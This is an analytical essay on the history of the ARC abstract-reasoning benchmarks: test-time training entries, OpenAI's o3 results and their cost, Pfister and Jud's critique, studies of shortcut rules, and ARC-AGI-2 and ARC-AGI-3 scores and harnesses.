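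Cole and Osman went on to Tufa Labs, an AI laboratory in Zurich, where MindsAI became the core research team. In the 2025 contest, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, they came third with 15.42%. According to ARC Prize, the winning team, NVARC, reached about 24% with a system that included an improved version of the ARChitects' test-time-trained model. Test-time training also works without a language model. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) treated the original puzzles as images, trained a vision model from scratch on ARC data and reached 60.4% with test-time training.

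### Older ideas, more money and better models

Test-time training is older than ARC. Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described learning from data close to each test case in 1992, and in 2020 Yu Sun and colleagues used the modern form to improve image classification on unfamiliar pictures. A researcher who knew this work could have tried it on ARC without having heard of Lab42.

The general idea still needed adapting. In the MIT experiment, the model solved 18 puzzles when trained on single pairs, and 29 when trained on practice puzzles that held out one example and showed the rest. Cole and Osman and the MIT group each present this way of building practice puzzles as their own contribution. The general idea was available to everyone in 2020, but the successful entries in that year's contest were all program searches. But the models available then were weaker, so this doesn't prove that the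 idea was hard to find.

The prize itself probably had a larger effect on how many people tried. Contestants submitted 17,789 entries in 2024, start-ups changed their plans, and several large companies told the organisers that they had begun internal projects. MindsAI lost its prize because of the requirement to publish code, and ARC Prize admitted that the rule suited such start-ups badly. But the rule also let other teams use the ARChitects' system, which contributed to NVARC's win in 2025.

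The ARChitects also added much of their own. Test-time training raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score on the public evaluation set from 18.3% to 44.5%, about half of the total gain. Generating answers under 16 variants of each puzzle raised it to 62.5%. They then used the same model to estimate the probability of every candidate answer in all 16 variants and multiplied the results, so an answer that was improbable in any one variant ranked lower. This raised the score to 67.6%, and a more systematic search for candidates raised it to 71.6%. MindsAI also used variants at the answering stage, but the scoring and the search were the ARChitects' work.

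Better open models made a smaller difference. With the same additions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 61.4%, about ten points less than the larger model. Barbadillo used a model with half a billion parameters because bigger ones were too slow for the contest. Cole and Osman got their 39% from LongT5, a 2021 model. Li and colleagues used a much newer Llama model but scored only 19% on the private set when they had to leave out test-time training to save computing time. They also had to cut back their program search, so the comparison isn't exact, but a newer model was clearly not enough.

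More computing time may have helped too. Cole and Osman reached 39% in two hours on a single graphics card, while the 2024 contest allowed 12 hours.

### What would have happened without the ARCathons

A jump of some kind would have come even without the ARCathons, because test-time training wasn't the only way past 50%. On the leaderboard that allowed commercial models, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on the semi-private set by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs and improve the best ones over several rounds. Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o. Both results depended on models released after the second ARCathon ended, not on test-time training.

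The ARCathons do seem to have prepared the offline jump. The highest-scoring team included winners of both ARCathons, the second-highest credited one of those winners with the central idea, and Barbadillo rebuilt the method from their interviews. All three used Hodel's generators. Without the ARCathons, these teams would probably have started from program search or ordinary fine-tuning, and the results without test-time training suggest that they would have scored well below 50%.

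How long the delay would have been depends on whether the MIT group found the method independently. If it did, other teams would have had the method by the end of 2024, too late for that year's contest but in time for the next. If the group took the idea from MindsAI, as Cole and Osman say, the delay could have been longer.

Cole might have worked on ARC even without a contest. But the contest gave his method a score on puzzles that nobody outside the organisation had seen, at a time when Lab42 itself had dismissed deep learning. Barbadillo could justify spending months guessing at missing details because he already knew the method worked.

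## What do o3 and its successors prove about abstract reasoning?

OpenAI beat the offline record within weeks of the 2024 contest. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet, who had long argued that language models cannot cope with novelty, called the result a genuine breakthrough. Two researchers at Lab42 replied that the score mostly exposed a weakness of ARC.

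### The test of December 2024

The two scores come from the same model, which made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. The token totals in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) work out to about 56,000 per sample in both runs, so the larger run seems to have used more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra samples added 12 percentage points, or about 1.6 for each doubling. The table also includes the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, with results from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

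| Version of o3 | Samples per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, less computing | 6 | 75.7% | not tested |
| Preview, more computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | not tested |
| Released, low effort | not given | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released, medium effort | not given | 53% | 2.9% |

The cost estimates differ because the preview was never on sale. ARC Prize first put the smaller run at about $20 per puzzle. Willison (2024) noted at the time, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, that ARC Prize gave no price for the larger run and said only that it used roughly 172 times as much computing. Multiplying the two gives about $346,000 for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize later used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which puts the smaller run at $2,680 and the larger at $456,000. None of these figures is what OpenAI spent. For comparison, ARC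 Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The released o3 had no direct training on ARC and scored 53%, down from the preview's 75.7%. But it was also a different model, tuned for chat, able to read images and limited to less computing power, so the drop doesn't show how much the ARC training had helped.

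The ARCathons probably did not contribute directly to the o3 preview. The only ARC puzzles it is known to have trained on were Chollet's from 2019, and he mentions neither Lab42 nor its contests in his account of the result. He lists test-time training, the method MindsAI had brought to ARC, as an alternative to what he thought o3 was doing. OpenAI gave no further details of the training. OpenAI could have used Hodel's puzzle generators, but there is no evidence that it did.

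### Chollet's reading of the result

Chollet now described a language model's memorised patterns as small programs. He argued that a new task needs a new program assembled from old ones, and he thought o3 could assemble one but GPT-4o couldn't. In his account, o3 searches through many chains of thought, which are step-by-step solutions in ordinary language, while some kind of evaluator model picks out the promising ones.

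He saw two weaknesses in this. First, a computer can test a Python program by running it on the examples, but only another model can evaluate a chain of thought, and it may do so badly on unfamiliar problems. Second, o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by itself.

Chollet did not consider o3 generally intelligent. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy, and he expected it to score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

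o3 scored 75.7% on the same set where GPT-4o scored 5%, which is good evidence that OpenAI had done more than build a larger model. Chollet admitted that his explanation of the rise was speculation, because OpenAI had not published how o3 works. His claim that the rise was a change in kind also needs qualifying, since GPT-4o had already reached 43% on these puzzles when Greenblatt supplied the search and the checking from outside. o3 was new in that it did not need this outside help.

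### Pfister and Jud's objection

In January 2025 Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accepted Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but denied that o3's score was due to intelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every ARC rule combines operations from a small, fixed set. Hodel's domain-specific language is their example of such a set. A solver therefore never has to work out how to represent the problem, which they regard as the harder part of most problem-solving.
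2. Every puzzle has exactly one right answer, and the examples come with theirs. A solver can test any candidate rule on them before submitting anything.
3. Under these conditions, trying out masses of combinations is enough, and o3 did this at great expense.
4. Most problems elsewhere allow only one try or a few. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver's mistake can cause a serious accident. Practising in a simulation helps only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it.

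They concluded that mass trial and error with ready-made operations cannot be the basis of general intelligence.

Pfister and Jud's third premise is the weakest. In the cheaper run, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, enough for about 3,350 guesses if each took only 100 tokens. Wind's program searched among millions of combinations but solved only about a fifth of the private puzzles, so o3 must have chosen its guesses far better. In Chollet's account, which Pfister and Jud quote, o3 also works without the exact check that their second premise describes.

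Pfister and Jud could answer that the good guesses came from knowledge gained in training, which counts as skill by their definition. They do give knowledge part of the credit. But their objection would then depend less on trial and error than on whether a model can solve problems its knowledge doesn't cover.

Pfister and Jud also accused competitors of developing their systems for the test instead of for intelligence. Some entrants had trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and the contest rules ignored the cost of this training. Others had run entries on the hidden set several hundred times, which let them probe it and adjust. Pfister and Jud were well placed to know this because they were contest organisers.

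They proposed replacing ARC with a test in about ten simulated worlds that the system would know nothing about in advance. In one, it might have to learn to control a robot on Mars and build housing for astronauts. In the next, it might have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and need to produce a particular chemical element. Other worlds could be a strategy game against people, or one where the system can only observe and predict. The system would never see the same world twice, and its score would depend on how efficiently it reached its goals.

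Chollet wants machines measured against people, on tasks that rely on human core knowledge. Pfister and Jud think this approach builds in human assumptions that may be false elsewhere. But without a human comparison, a low score on the gas planet would be hard to interpret. Pfister and Jud also leave open how to weigh efficiency against the variety of worlds.

Lab42 had promoted ARC in 2022 as a way to measure progress towards human-level AI, but in this article its head of research concluded that ARC could not do so. The criticism applies to the ARCathons at least as much as to o3, since hand-written program search is the purest form of trial and error. Pfister and Jud still agreed with Chollet that ARC had served well as a research tool.

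### Intended rules and shortcuts

A correct grid doesn't show which rule a model used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025), Melanie Mitchell's group therefore gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 ConceptARC test inputs and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, another that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

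In one puzzle, the correct output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colour codes, sort them by number and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours.

With text input and Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people on their first attempt. About 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people's share would be about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures,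 while the models read digits, which make rules about numbers more likely.

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Given Python tools as well, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the inputs but drew the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy therefore understated its grasp of the concepts in images, after overstating it in text. Most of o3's correct grids came with the intended rule, which is evidence against the view that it merely stumbled on answers. But the results also show that its ARC score cannot be read directly as a measure of humanlike abstraction.

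*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model with a 63.5% success rate failed evenly across puzzles, it would solve all ten grids in only about 1% of them. The models therefore seem to have mastered some rules but grasped many others poorly. The study covers only models with downloadable weights, which are some way behind the strongest models.

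### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2026 contest

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but its rules have more steps, and the steps interact. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained testers solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored below 3%, but by December 2025 ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that refines the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

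Offline entries caught up a year later. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and confirms that it comes from hidden puzzles. Tufa Labs, home of the former MindsAI team, finished second.

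Pfister and Jud had called o3's method inefficient, but that complaint doesn't apply to programs that run offline within a contest's limits. Trial and error alone hasn't come close to these scores either. In 2026, Case and Danger built a search system without any neural network, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. That is impressive for so little computation, but far below 91%, even allowing for the different puzzle sets.

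The charge of optimising for the test looks stronger than it did in 2025, because the foundation now largely shares it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. After enough of this practice, few hidden puzzles are really new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both sets of grid puzzles, on purpose or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This proves that the model was familiar with ARC's format, but not that training had replaced reasoning.

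### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

Chollet said in December 2024, before Pfister and Jud's article, that work had begun on a test that would abandon the grid-puzzle format. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, played with a few keys or mouse clicks. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing.

Wasted actions lower the score. If a typical human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and the run stops there. Later levels count more. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, but it can't reveal what an untried button does. To rule out success by luck, the designers also checked that random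 play of up to a million steps didn't beat any level after the introductory one.

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games.

The difference is in the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during the test. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote and lost the rest of its reasoning after each move. The provider adapter preserved that reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had argued for both features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

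Astra's scores at different reasoning settings suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, but with the adapter it scored over 98% at both. People also remember their earlier reasoning, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies under equal conditions. Neither contains hints about the games. By contrast, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

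The December figures, as Faisal reports them, show the same gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, its mid-year entry was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code.

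### Pfister and Jud's premises after ARC-AGI-3

The first two premises still fit the grid puzzles, but not ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out what matters in each game and every check on a guess uses up an action. Astra nevertheless needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and planned with them. Pfister and Jud had argued that simulation works only in domains that are already well understood. Astra built its model of each game while playing it, which is the best evidence so far against their conclusion.

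Pfister and Jud's point about problems that allow few tries is still largely untested. A bad move in ARC-AGI-3 usually lowers the score, and some games have an undo key, whereas a driving mistake can't be undone. The games all use coloured grids and human core knowledge, so they are much less varied than the worlds Pfister and Jud had in mind. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, though the foundation deliberately made the hidden games unlike the published ones.

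According to Faisal, the organisers think ARC-AGI-3 and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, involve the same abilities. Mathematicians can check a proof and discard failed attempts at no risk, so this one does not refute the fourth premise either, although it is a far greater achievement than winning a grid game. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. That is closer to Pfister and Jud's first premise, that the hard part of a problem is finding a way to represent it.
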